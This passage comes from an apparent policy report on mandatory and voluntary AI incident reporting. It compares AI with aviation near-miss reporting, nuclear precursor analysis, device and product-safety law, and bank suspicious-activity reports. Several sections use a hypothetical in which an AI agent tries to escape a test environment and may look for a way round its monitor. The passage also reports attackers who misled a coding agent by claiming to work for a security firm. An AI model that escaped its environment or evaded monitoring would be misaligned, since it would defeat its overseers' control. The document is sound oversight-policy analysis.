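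CSET, the Georgetown center that published Dixon and Frase's work, also proposes a hybrid, but it separates mandatory from voluntary reports differently. Companies would have to report the incidents the rules cover, and a voluntary system would collect other incidents. Members of the public and journalists could file reports too. Near-miss reports could be mandatory under this system, and Dixon and Frase propose making them so in their 2025 report.

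Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society supports her proposal by comparing AI with aviation, where the government doesn't have to learn about failures from the news. But Europe and the United States both require reports of some aviation near misses. Europe requires reports of hundreds of kinds of event that harm nobody, while the United States requires reports of the most serious near misses and also runs NASA's voluntary reporting system. The comparison better supports a short compulsory list of near misses, with voluntary reporting for the rest.

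Even without that comparison, there is a case for the hybrid. A company that volunteers a near miss has less reason to have lawyers strip the informative details from the report than one required to report it. Adam Thierer, who worries about low-value reports, told Bloomberg Government that he would prefer a focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities.

Critics reply that companies will leave out the events they most want to hide. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, has seen this in cybersecurity. When companies don't have to announce a breach, he says, customers find out only when they are notified that their information is on the dark web. CSET also found that voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared.

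The protection that NASA's voluntary reporting system offers pilots is most useful to them when radar or another crew has probably already recorded the mistake, and least useful when nobody else knows about it. NASA warns that its reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is. A voluntary AI channel would probably have the same bias, collecting near misses that outsiders might discover anyway more reliably than those that stayed inside a company's test environment.

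The bias is worse if only the company can report. A pilot can write to NASA without the airline's permission. The October guidance instead asks organizations to share their near misses voluntarily with NIST's center for advanced AI and a security center at the NSA, after meeting any legal reporting duties. An engineer who disagrees with a decision not to report would need a separate way to do so.

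Companies also have less to gain from reporting than pilots do. According to National Law Review, the guidance doesn't address legal privilege, which can let a company withhold internal documents from an opponent in court. The lawyer who wrote the article advises companies to have their lawyers direct investigations where appropriate. This advice is sensible for the company but unlikely to produce candid reports. The terms could still improve, since MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine what AI needs for information sharing and reporting.

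NASA can offer pilots protection only because the FAA has penalties to waive. Without a federal reporting law for AI, the government has much less to offer a company in return for reporting its mistakes. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. Mandatory rules like these could make a voluntary channel for near misses more attractive, if using it gave companies some protection from penalties.

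Requiring near-miss reports wouldn't by itself stop concealment either, as the Danish controllers showed. People from several organizations usually witness a collision-avoidance advisory, but the developer may be the only witness to a blocked escape attempt at stage (b). A regulator would therefore need the power to inspect logs as well as the right to receive reports.

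## Degraded safety conditions at nuclear plants

The illustrative list for AI agents left out stage (a), the wrong network setting. American nuclear regulation covers this kind of case by requiring a plant to report that it has lost a safeguard, even if the reactor ran normally throughout and released nothing.

### The phone call and the written report

Two federal rules create the duty. The first, 10 CFR 50.72, requires the company that runs a reactor to telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the government's online text of the rule, includes three eight-hour items that a plant can meet without any release of radiation:

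- The plant or one of its main safety barriers is "seriously degraded". The barriers are the metal tubes around the fuel, the steel vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water, and the containment building.
- The plant is in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades safety. This is a state that the company's engineers didn't examine when they showed that the plant was safe.
- Something could have prevented the plant from performing a safety function, such as shutting down the reactor, removing leftover heat or controlling a release of radioactive material.

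The second rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written report within 60 days of discovery. According to the eCFR's *Licensee event report system*, the rule covers the same three conditions and several others, including most cases in which a plant operates in a way its technical specifications prohibit. The company must explain what happened, what caused each failure, how staff found it, what other equipment could have done the same job, and what it will change.

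A company must phone the NRC about a lost safety function only if the problem still exists when someone discovers it, because the call is for emergency response. The written report is for learning, so the company must also report problems that existed at any time in the previous three years. If workers fixed a fault last year without realizing how serious it was, the company must send the NRC a written report but does not have to call.

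In December 2023, a faulty circuit card closed a valve at the Hatch 2 reactor in Georgia and disabled an emergency cooling system for about four hours. Nobody needed the system and others were available, but the company still filed a report, which appears in the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). A month earlier, workers at Dresden 2 in Illinois had found air in a pipe in the same kind of system and removed it within 38 minutes. The company reported this too. Because it could withdraw the report later, it didn't have to determine before the deadline whether the system would have worked. A study then showed that it would have, and the company withdrew the report.

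Under the safety-function item, the company does not have to report the failure of a single component if backup equipment in the same system was available. But it must file a written report if one cause disables two independent sets of safety equipment. A broken pump is fairly routine, but if the same mistake also broke its backup, the two were less independent than the designers thought.

### Why staff can recognize a departure

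Before a reactor starts, the company writes a safety analysis report, which explains how the plant would withstand possible accidents. It also proposes technical specifications, which list the equipment that must work, the tests it must pass, and how long it can be out of service. The NRC reviews both documents. The technical specifications become part of the license, and the company needs the NRC's approval to change them.

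Hatch's specifications allowed 14 days to restore the cooling system. The staff could therefore check the plant against a document instead of debating how dangerous four hours without the system had been. The "unanalyzed condition" item covers situations that the document's writers missed. During an event, the company must also tell the NRC about any plant behavior "that is not understood".

Even with a written baseline, a reporting rule needs a severity threshold. Plants once had to report any condition outside their "design basis", the conditions and limits their designers had planned for. NRC staff recommended dropping this requirement because some of the reports had little safety significance, and the NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back such reporting. The remaining requirements use words such as "seriously"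 and "significantly", so plants again have to make some of the judgments that the baseline was supposed to replace.

In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry trade group, petitioned the NRC to go further and stop requiring immediate notice of any nonemergency event. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) is a staff request for permission to propose eliminating some of these requirements. The three items above were still in force in July 2026.

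The reports also depend on inspections. In 2024, a diesel generator at the Waterford plant in Louisiana could not perform its function for 94 days. The company did not report the problem under 50.73, and the NRC identified it through an inspection finding. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026) says that NRC staff have since recommended changes that could cut direct inspection hours by 38%. If the NRC adopts them, it will have fewer chances to find problems that companies don't report.

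### Calculating how close an event came

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC created the Accident Sequence Precursor program, which estimates the probability that an event would have led to core damage (severe overheating of the reactor's fuel). The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains that reviewers initially screen out about 85% of the written reports. Analysts examine the rest more closely, using a computer model of the plant when needed. The model contains the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could damage the core, with a probability for each failure.

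The calculation depends on what happened. If something disturbed the reactor, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability:

P(core damage | the disturbance and the failures that occurred)

They treat everything that went wrong as certain and leave the remaining equipment at its usual chance of failing. If a safeguard was missing but nothing disturbed the reactor, they calculate how much the missing safeguard added to the risk:

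Increase in probability = (yearly rate with the fault − normal yearly rate) × years the fault lasted

Suppose a plant's chance of core damage is normally 1 in 100,000 a year, and 5 in 100,000 a year while a generator is broken (both numbers are invented). If the generator is broken for three months, the added chance of core damage is 4 in 100,000 × 0.25, or 1 in 100,000.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* gives the cutoffs:

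| Probability, or increase in probability | NRC's term |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in 1,000,000 | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC includes in reports to Congress |

The lowest cutoff can be higher for events that disturb the reactor. Analysts calculate the chance of core damage if the affected plant permanently lost its normal feedwater and its condenser, which usually carry away the reactor's heat. If that chance is above 1 in a million, it becomes the cutoff, which keeps routine shutdowns off the list.

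In March 2024, a main transformer at Waterford failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. The fire also damaged another transformer, so some of the safety equipment lost outside power and ran on a diesel generator. Analysts used the model to estimate the probability of core damage, given the shutdown and the damaged transformer. Core damage would have required further failures, and they estimated its probability at 6 in a million. Waterford's cutoff was 18 in a million, so the event wasn't a precursor. The company still had to report it, because an automatic shutdown of a running reactor is reportable regardless of the estimated probability of core damage.

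Four months later, a loss of outside power at South Texas 1 did count as a precursor, even though its probability was only 4 in a million, because the cutoff there was lower. An event's probability is therefore more informative than whether it was labeled a precursor.

The NRC can add up its precursor scores because they are probabilities, unlike European aviation's scores, which come from fixed weights. Two of the 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 account for about 65% of the total risk, which a count of reports would not have shown. The program also showed that precursors involving diesel generators had risen to 16 in three years, tying the record.

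The 74 precursors are the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began. The NRC concludes from its trends that its oversight and the industry's management of risk are effective. This is plausible, but the counts, like aviation's accident rates, can't separate the effect of reporting from other causes.

The calculation can also reveal serious danger at a plant where no incident has occurred. In early 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The corrosion and other faults at the plant together raised the probability of core damage by 6 in 1,000. The corrosion had continued for years before anyone recognized it, and no reporting rule could have helped during that time.

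### Davis-Besse in 1977 and Three Mile Island

An earlier event at the same plant shows what can go wrong after a company files a report. On September 24, 1977, a false signal reduced the flow of water to one of the plant's steam generators. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system opened nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A gauge seemed to show plenty of water in the system, so the operators turned off the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. After about 20 minutes they realized what had happened and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the core was unharmed.

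The company reported the event to the NRC, and engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's designer, studied it. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny later found that one of these engineers, Bert Dunn, had warned colleagues in February 1978 that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. He wanted Babcock & Wilcox to tell its customers' operators to leave the pumps on. Another department questioned whether this might cause a different problem. Nobody settled the question, and Babcock & Wilcox never sent the instructions.

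On March 28, 1979, a relief valve stuck open at another reactor designed by Babcock & Wilcox, the second unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The same kind of reading misled the operators, and they cut back the emergency pumps. About half of the core melted.

The NRC later estimated that the 1977 event had a 1 in 1,000 probability of leading to core damage. At least ten other events before the accident had estimated probabilities at least ten times as high, so the 1977 event would not have stood out in a ranking by probability. Someone had to recognize, as Dunn did, that operators at similar plants would probably make the same mistake, and someone then had to warn those operators.

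Once operators knew the lesson, it was fairly easy to apply. In February 1980 a relief valve stuck open at Crystal River in Florida, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Many of the instruments had failed, and the operator decided there wasn't enough information to justify stopping the emergency pumps. About 43,000 gallons of water spilled into the containment building, but the core survived.

Even now, a written report under 50.73 must mention similar earlier events only if they happened "at the same plant". The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident, partly to spread such lessons between companies. The NRC also publishes its precursor analyses. An AI law that required reports but made nobody responsible for warning other developers would repeat the failure of 1977.

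### What an AI developer's baseline would be

No AI developer has an equivalent of regulator-approved technical specifications. The closest documents are the safety framework and model report in the EU's Code of Practice, but they mainly describe how a company manages risk rather than define the exact state its safeguards must be in each day.

The "security-critical" proposal mentioned earlier, from Ortega (2025), *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would set a baseline for reporting. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", which is a type of safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, in which evidence supports specific claims and those claims support a broader conclusion.

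For example, a developer might conclude that its model poses no unacceptable cyber threat. One supporting claim could be that the model can't help a technically skilled person who lacks security expertise to find and exploit a software weakness under realistic conditions. The developer would need evidence for that claim, such as test results.

An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate emergency containment, examine the model and investigate the cause. It could also require all relevant developers to make improvements, the step that was missing after Davis-Besse.

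Ortega wrote the proposal for publicly released systems, so it wouldn't cover the earlier example of an agent in a test environment. He notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use as well. If they did, whether they had to report stages (a) and (b) would depend on what they had claimed:

| Claim in the developer's case | (a) A wrong setting opens the network | (b) Agent tries to get out, monitor stops it |
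|---|---|---|
| The test environment has no connection to the internet | Report, because the claim is false | Report, if the developer hasn't already done so |
| The agent doesn't try to leave its environment | No report | Report, because it tried |
| The monitor stops any attempt to leave | No report | No report, because it worked |
| The risk of escape is acceptably low | Depends on the developer's judgment | Depends on the developer's judgment |

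Under the first claim, the developer must report stage (a) as soon as it discovers the wrong setting, without estimating what an agent might have done.

A safety case can still miss behavior that its writers never thought of. In May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board. Under a reporting rule based on safety cases, that part of the discovery might not have been reportable if the case made no claim about agents communicating with one another. The nuclear rules cover such gaps with their "unanalyzed condition" item, and an AI rule based on safety cases would probably need something similar.

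### If developers write their own baseline

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of this approach: a developer that makes more precise claims would file more reports and look less safe. A developer that claims its test environment has no internet connection must report a wrong setting, while one that claims only an acceptable level of risk can usually decide that its claim still holds.

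Nuclear companies also write the first drafts of their own specifications, but the NRC has to approve them, and it publishes standard specifications for the main reactor designs. An AI regulator could likewise prescribe some of the claims and word them so that an inspector can check them. This would be harder than it is for reactors, because AI models and the ways people use them change within months. An agency without enough technical staff might approve vague claims.

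The regulator would also have to control revisions. Under 50.73, a company doesn't have to report a breach of its technical specifications if a revision made the condition permissible before anyone discovered the breach. This exception is fairly harmless when the NRC approves every revision. But if AI developers could edit their cases freely, it would let them weaken a claim before looking for violations. One remedy is to have developers file a dated copy of each version with the regulator, which would judge each event by the version in force when it happened.

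Precise claims could cause the opposite problem, because "any event" that weakens a claim would count, however small its effect. A prompt that gets slightly further than earlier ones might have to be reported. Ortega limits his proposal to extreme threats to national security, which helps, but the NRC's experience with the design-basis requirement suggests that the trigger would also need a word like "significantly".

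### Without a model of catastrophe

The NRC can rank events because it has a model of each plant and long records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. AI has no accepted equivalent. Even Bouke's calculation gives only the chance of an escape.

This limitation is serious for a precursor program but less so for a duty to report. Neither nuclear rule requires a company to calculate a probability before it reports, because the NRC's analysts do that afterward.

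The nuclear models also have gaps. In July 2024, most of the NRC's plant models still left out fires or floods that start inside the plant. Yet a 1975 fire that started inside the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama has one of the highest scores on the NRC's list, 4 in 10.

A safety case could also help a regulator rank reports, though more roughly. Officials could look up which conclusion relied on the failed claim and what other evidence still supported that conclusion. At stage (a), the isolation has failed but the monitor still works, so the report would rank below one in which both had failed.

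This ranking is reliable only if the safeguards are independent. Unlike a broken pump, an agent can try to defeat the remaining safeguards. If it has found an open network, it may also look for a way around the monitor, and counting the remaining safeguards would then make stage (a) look safer than it is.

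## Could-have-caused-harm tests in device and product law

Makers of medical devices and consumer goods more often have to judge what a fault might have done, whereas nuclear operators can compare a missing safeguard with an approved document. Suppose a heart monitor freezes for a minute and the patient is fine. The maker's answer to whether someone could have died may depend on whether it imagines the same minute with a sicker patient, the same monitor freezing again next month, or every monitor of that model in every hospital.

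The wording matters for AI because proposals for near-miss reporting usually rely on some version of "could have caused harm". Wei and Heim define near misses this way, but they don't claim that a regulator could apply their definition as it stands. Two American and two European laws use more precise wording.

### Four wordings

In the United States, a device manufacturer must report a malfunction to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if a recurrence in the same device or a similar one "would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury" (FDA, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me*). This applies even if nobody was hurt. Malfunctions make up most of the device reports the agency receives each year, though FDA (2024) gives no exact share.

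The European Union regulates medical devices under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). Its definition of a serious incident, which the Croatian regulator HALMED reproduces in *Adverse incidents*, includes any incident that "directly or indirectly led, might have led or might lead" to death, a serious decline in someone's health or a serious public health threat. "Might have led" covers harm that the incident could have caused with worse luck, and "might lead" covers harm that could still happen. *MDCG 2023-3* (2023), official guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, summarizes both phrases as the potential to lead to such an outcome.

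Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, an American manufacturer, distributor or retailer must immediately inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product "contains a defect which could create a substantial product hazard". The company must report even if the defect hasn't caused an event. Whether a defect creates such a hazard can depend on how many defective products the company has sold.

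The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, has two reporting triggers. A manufacturer must report an accident if its product caused death or serious harm to someone's health. It must also notify the authorities if it "considers or has reason to believe" that a product is dangerous, meaning that normal or reasonably foreseeable use carries more than the minimum acceptable risk. The table below covers only the second trigger because the first requires actual harm.

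| Law | What the company has to imagine | Evidence required | Likelihood of harm required |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device rule | The malfunction happens again, in this device or a similar one | Information that "reasonably suggests" a reportable malfunction | "Likely", which FDA interprets loosely |
| EU device regulation | The same incident turns out worse, or a later one does | A reasonably possible link between the device and the incident | "Might" |
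| US Consumer Product Safety Act | People go on using all the defective units | Information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" | The defect "could" create a substantial risk |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | People use the product normally or in other foreseeable ways | "Reason to believe" the product is dangerous | More than the minimum acceptable risk |

How strong the evidence of a problem must be and how likely the problem must be to cause harm are separate thresholds. A company can be certain that a malfunction happened but doubt that it could hurt anyone, or be certain that a defect would be deadly but doubt that its product has it. The Consumer Product Safety Act sets both thresholds low. A company must report if it reasonably suspects that something could create a substantial risk, even if it doesn't expect an injury.

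The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act used nearly the same words as the device regulation. It defined a serious incident as one that "leads, might have led or might lead" to a listed harm. The final Act dropped the last two possibilities. So the AI Act doesn't require a report of the misread scan that a second doctor caught, but the device regulation may if the diagnostic model is a medical device. The developer could reply that no model reads every scan correctly and that this one performed as well as promised. For some expected problems of this kind, the European Union requires manufacturers to report a significant increase instead of each case.

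### How FDA decides what is "likely"

FDA's guidance *Medical Device Reporting for Manufacturers* (2016) sets a much lower bar for "likely" than ordinary English, in which the word suggests a chance of more than half. A malfunction is reportable if the chance that a recurrence would cause death or serious injury is "not remote". It is also reportable on other grounds, such as a failure of the device's essential function that could cause serious harm.

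Take an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein. The pump stops without sounding its alarm, but a nurse notices and the patient is fine. The manufacturer would reason roughly like this:

1. The pump malfunctioned, because it didn't perform as intended.
2. The company doesn't have to estimate whether the fault will happen again. FDA presumes that it will.
3. Next time the patient may depend more heavily on the drug and no nurse may be nearby, so the chance of serious harm isn't remote.
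4. The company must report within 30 days. If it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, it has five working days.

Fixing the pump during routine maintenance doesn't remove the duty. The company can decide not to report if its information would lead a qualified person, such as a doctor, nurse or biomedical engineer, to reasonably conclude that a recurrence was unlikely to cause serious harm. But the regulation, FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), requires the company to keep that information on file and let the agency's staff inspect it.

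If the same fault later kills a patient at another hospital, FDA also presumes that any recurrence is likely to cause death or serious injury, so the company must report each one it learns of. The presumption lasts until the malfunction has caused no further deaths or serious injuries for two years, or the company has data showing that the chance of another is remote. The law firm Covington (2016) notes that an earlier draft of the guidance had removed the two-year limit.

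These presumptions replace some difficult predictions with facts that a company can look up. But the second one applies only after a death or serious injury, which is too late if the first death is part of a catastrophe. An AI law could make it apply earlier. For example, once any developer's agent had escaped a test environment by a particular route, other developers would have to report an attempt by the same route without estimating how dangerous it was. To do this, they would need to be told about the first escape.

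FDA does not define "remote" numerically. Its separate rule on correcting and removing devices uses the phrase "reasonable probability" of serious harm, which is no more exact. Device makers can at least draw on decades of practice to interpret these words.

### One recurrence or ten thousand

The FDA presumes that a malfunction will recur but doesn't say how many times. Its guidance refers to the chance of harm from "a recurrence", which a company could reasonably read to mean a single recurrence.

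Suppose an AI model makes an error that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing serious harm each time. A company that imagines one recurrence could call that remote. But if the error happens 10,000 times, and each chance is independent of the others, the probability of at least one serious harm is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. Ten thousand errors may not take long. An assistant that answers 10 million questions a day and makes this error once in every 100,000 answers would get there in 100 days (all these numbers are invented).

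| Times the error happens | Chance of at least one serious harm | Expected number of serious harms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 10 |

The assumption of independence matters because the figure of 1 in 10,000 might instead reflect doubt about whether the error is dangerous at all. There might be a 1-in-10,000 chance that the error hurts someone every time it happens, and otherwise it never hurts anyone. Then the chance of any harm stays at 1 in 10,000 however often the error happens, but in the bad case 10,000 errors hurt 10,000 people. The expected number of harms from 10,000 errors is one under either assumption. The expected number is therefore safer to put in a law than the chance of at least one harm, because nobody has to settle which assumption is right.

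The Consumer Product Safety Act comes closest to this approach because it takes account of the number of products sold. In its interpretation of the Act, CPSC (2019) says most defects could present a substantial hazard if the public is exposed to significant numbers of defective products, or if the injury would be serious or likely. Companies rarely know the level of exposure or risk when a defect first appears, so CPSC urges them to report if in doubt.

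For a widely used AI model, though, counting every use can make almost any error reportable. The assistant above would make its error 36,500 times a year. If the law required a report whenever the chance of at least one serious harm in a year exceeded 1%, the company would have to report the error even if each occurrence had only a 1-in-3.6-million chance of causing serious harm. A law based on all uses therefore needs a higher threshold than one based on a single event.

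### What counts as the same malfunction

When an infusion pump stops twice for the same reason, engineers can usually agree that the malfunction recurred. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so a company has to decide how broadly to describe an error before it can tell whether the error recurred.

Suppose a model makes a million factual errors in a year. One hundred of them are wrong drug doses, and ten of those cause serious harm. If the malfunction is "giving a wrong dose", each recurrence has a 1-in-10 chance of causing serious harm, which is not remote. If it is "making a factual error", the chance falls to 1 in 100,000, so a company that wants to avoid reporting could choose the broader description. The expected number of serious harms is ten under both descriptions, which is another advantage of counting across all uses. A company could also describe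 the error too narrowly, as one exact sentence that the model will probably never repeat. The law would have to rule that out, perhaps by requiring companies to group errors by cause and by the kind of harm they could lead to.

General-purpose models also have too many uses for a single estimate of harm. A wrong dose does no harm in a short story but could be fatal in a pharmacy's software. Device law limits this problem with a test of whether a device performed as intended, and FDA counts the claims on a device's label as part of its specifications. But an AI developer may promise very little about any particular use. CPSC also considers "reasonably foreseeable use or misuse", which suits AI better, although a developer may not know what other companies have built with its model.

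Updates raise a different problem. FDA requires reports if a malfunction would be dangerous in a "similar" device, generally one with the same basic safety and performance characteristics, intended use and official classification. Two versions of an AI model released a month apart could have the same purpose and still fail in different ways. If each update counted as a new product, a company could escape FDA's presumption about past harm by updating its model before the two years were up. If the presumption always carried over, the company might have to keep reporting because of a fault it had already fixed. A sensible compromise would be to carry the presumption over until the company's tests showed that the new version no longer had the dangerous fault. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation reflects part of this difficulty by including a product's "evolving, learning and predictive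 functionalities" among the factors for judging its safety.

A company also needs to know whether to assume that its safeguards would fail. At stage (b) of the earlier example, the developer's monitor blocked an agent's attempt to escape. A repeat of the attempt would harm nobody if the monitor worked again, but if the monitor failed, the agent might go on to delete an outside company's records. Commission guidance under Europe's previous device laws called for companies to report an incident if a repeat might cause serious harm, even if luck or hospital staff had prevented that harm the first time.

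The developer could instead assume that the monitor fails at its usual rate, as in the nuclear calculations. If the monitor missed 1 attempt in 50, one more attempt would have a 2% chance of getting past it, but 200 independent attempts would have about a 98% chance of at least one success.

### Choosing the words for an AI law

Lawmakers have at least four ways to make "could have caused harm" more exact.

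**Per-event probability.** The law could base the test on how likely one recurrence is to cause serious harm. This is the simplest test because the company needs no usage figures. It may be adequate for a rare event, such as an agent's escape from a test environment, but it works badly for small errors in a popular product.

**Fleet-wide probability.** The law could base the test on how much harm to expect across every copy and use of a model. This works well for small, frequent errors, but the developer has to know roughly how often they happen. A developer can estimate that for a service it runs on its own computers, but not easily for a model whose weights anyone can download and run privately.

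Section 15(j) of the Consumer Product Safety Act lets CPSC declare by rule that certain product characteristics are substantial hazards. CPSC has listed hand-held hair dryers without protection against electric shock in water, so a company that discovers it has sold one doesn't have to estimate how many people might be electrocuted. But CPSC can list a characteristic only if it is readily observable, voluntary standards already address it, those standards have reduced injuries, and most of the industry complies with them. Few AI failures would meet these conditions today, so an AI regulator would need the power to list a failure before the industry had agreed on how to prevent it.

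The law could use a reasonable-person standard, requiring a report whenever a reasonable developer with the same information would conclude that serious harm was possible. CPSC goes further and treats a company as knowing what it would have learned by investigating complaints and other claims about its product with due care. A similar rule could cover some cases where a developer failed to notice what its agents had done. After the false murder tip to Philadelphia police, for example, a regulator could have asked whether a careful developer would have read its logs sooner. That would stretch CPSC's wording, which mainly concerns information a company has already received.

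The AI industry has few settled practices, so it is also unclear what a reasonable developer would do. A regulator or court would usually decide this after something had gone wrong. FDA and CPSC both make it less risky to report in doubtful cases by letting a company report without admitting fault. An AI law could easily do the same.

A test based on defects would also have a gap. Under CPSC's interpretation, a knife isn't defective for being sharp, because the sharpness that makes it dangerous also makes it useful. By the same reasoning, a developer could argue that a model's skill at finding weaknesses in software isn't a defect.

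The four options can be combined. The wording below is an illustration and doesn't come from any law or proposal:

For example, a law could require a developer to report a failure if the information it has reasonably supports the conclusion that failures with the same cause could be expected to lead to at least one death or serious injury within a year, across all foreseeable uses. The test would also cover information the developer would have had if it had taken due care.

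The assistant's 1-in-10,000 error would clearly qualify, with an expected 3.65 serious harms a year, but an error with a 1-in-10-million chance of harm would not. The wording is much less useful for catastrophes, because nobody can estimate their probability well enough to calculate an expected number of deaths. It would be better to name events like the theft of model weights or an agent's escape from its developer's control, and require a report whenever one happens.

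## Suspected misuse and the banking model

Device and product laws deal with faults, but an AI model can work perfectly while someone tries to use it for a crime. Banks have the same problem, since a wire transfer can go through correctly and still move drug money. Since 1996, American banks have sent the government suspicious activity reports, or SARs, when they suspect a customer of breaking the law, without waiting for proof.

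### What a bank has to report

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to report a transaction that meets three conditions:

- Someone conducted or attempted it through the bank, so a transfer that the bank blocked can count.
- It involves at least $5,000, alone or added to related transactions.
- The bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer. In the last two cases, the bank must also have found no reasonable explanation.

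The phrase "has reason to suspect" covers a bank that had the facts but failed to draw the obvious conclusion, so a bank can't escape the duty to report by declining to think about what it knows.

The dollar threshold varies. According to the eCFR, it is $2,000 for money transmitters, which are nonbank companies that send money for customers. The FDIC, a federal bank regulator, sets it at $25,000 for suspected crimes in which the bank can't identify a suspect.

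A bank must report suspicious facts within 30 days of first detecting them, or within 60 if it needs the time to identify a suspect. If the crime is still going on and needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone the police at once.

The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and it must refuse to hand the report over even if someone subpoenas it in a lawsuit. Otherwise a money launderer would know to move the money. But the secrecy also means an innocent customer never gets to correct a mistake. The customer can't successfully sue over the report either, because the law protects banks and their employees from liability for filing it.

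### How much investigators use the reports

The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department, which keeps them in a database that investigators can search. In a 2020 report, the Government Accountability Office estimated that 72% of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies used Bank Secrecy Act reports, which include SARs, in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

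The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions in 2018 and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of only 4% of their SARs. This is compatible with most investigators using the database, because they can do so even if most of the reports in it are never useful. The 4% figure also probably understates use, since an investigator can read a report without contacting the bank that filed it.

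Officials have started to discourage the least useful filings. In October 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators said in guidance that a bank doesn't have to file a report merely because a customer's deposits are close to $10,000, the level above which banks must report cash transactions. They also said that a bank doesn't have to write down why it decided not to file.

### From a blocked transfer to a blocked request

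If a chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, or an AI agent refuses to break into a water utility, a law modeled on the banking rule would still require the developer to report the user's attempt.

A developer can usually see the user's requests, the model's answers, any alerts from its monitoring software, and whether the user tried again with different wording. It can't see what the user does elsewhere, and it knows much less than a bank about who the user is, because banks must verify their customers' identities, while a chatbot account may need little more than an email address. If another company has built a product on the model, the developer may know only that company's identity.

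The evidence of misuse is stronger for cyberattacks than for most weapons. A user who asks about a pathogen has only asked a question, which is usually legal, but when an agent scans a company's network, the developer has a record of the action, including the target and the commands. In 2025 Anthropic found that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organizations. The attackers had told the model that they worked for a security firm. Anthropic banned the accounts and notified victims and the authorities.

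Danger can't be measured in a unit as convenient as the dollar. The closest substitute is probably the severity of the harm the user seems to want, with a list of the worst kinds, such as mass killing, chemical or biological weapons, and attacks on critical infrastructure. But severity can't be the only condition, because the law would then require reports on people writing thrillers. It would also have to require signs that the user is serious, such as a named target, a date, attempts to buy materials, or persistence after several refusals.

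Two details of the banking rule would work well for AI reporting. Banks add related transactions together, so a customer can't avoid a report by splitting $5,000 into smaller sums. An AI developer would have to consider a user's requests together, because someone can divide a weapons project into questions that each look harmless. Banks also look for an innocent explanation before they file a report. A developer could check whether a user who asks about pathogens works at a laboratory that studies them.

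Who receives a report of suspected misuse should depend on how urgent it is. If someone appears ready to attack a school, the developer should call the police. Less urgent suspicions could go to a central unit like FinCEN, which the United States does not have for AI. Such a unit could notice that one person had asked three companies' chatbots about different parts of the same plan.

### What developers publish and refer to the police

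Developers already publish a good deal about misuse, though they choose the cases. The Future of Life Institute lists eight reports from OpenAI between February 2024 and October 2025, covering state-linked hackers and covert influence campaigns. By November 2025, Anthropic had published two broad misuse reports, and Google had published one on misuse of its Gemini models. Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans and its reports of child sexual abuse material. American law requires online services to report such material when they find it, but doesn't require them to look for it.

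Developers have more freedom over threats of violence. OpenAI said in 2025 that it may refer a user to the police if human reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By contrast, China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report users' misuse to the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute. That duty is not limited to catastrophic harm and is part of a system for controlling online information, which shows how far a reporting duty can extend if its list of offenses is broad.

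### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attacker

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and wounded 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities" but hadn't told the police, according to Global News' *OpenAI’s handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. Canadian privacy law allowed OpenAI to tell the police but didn't require it.

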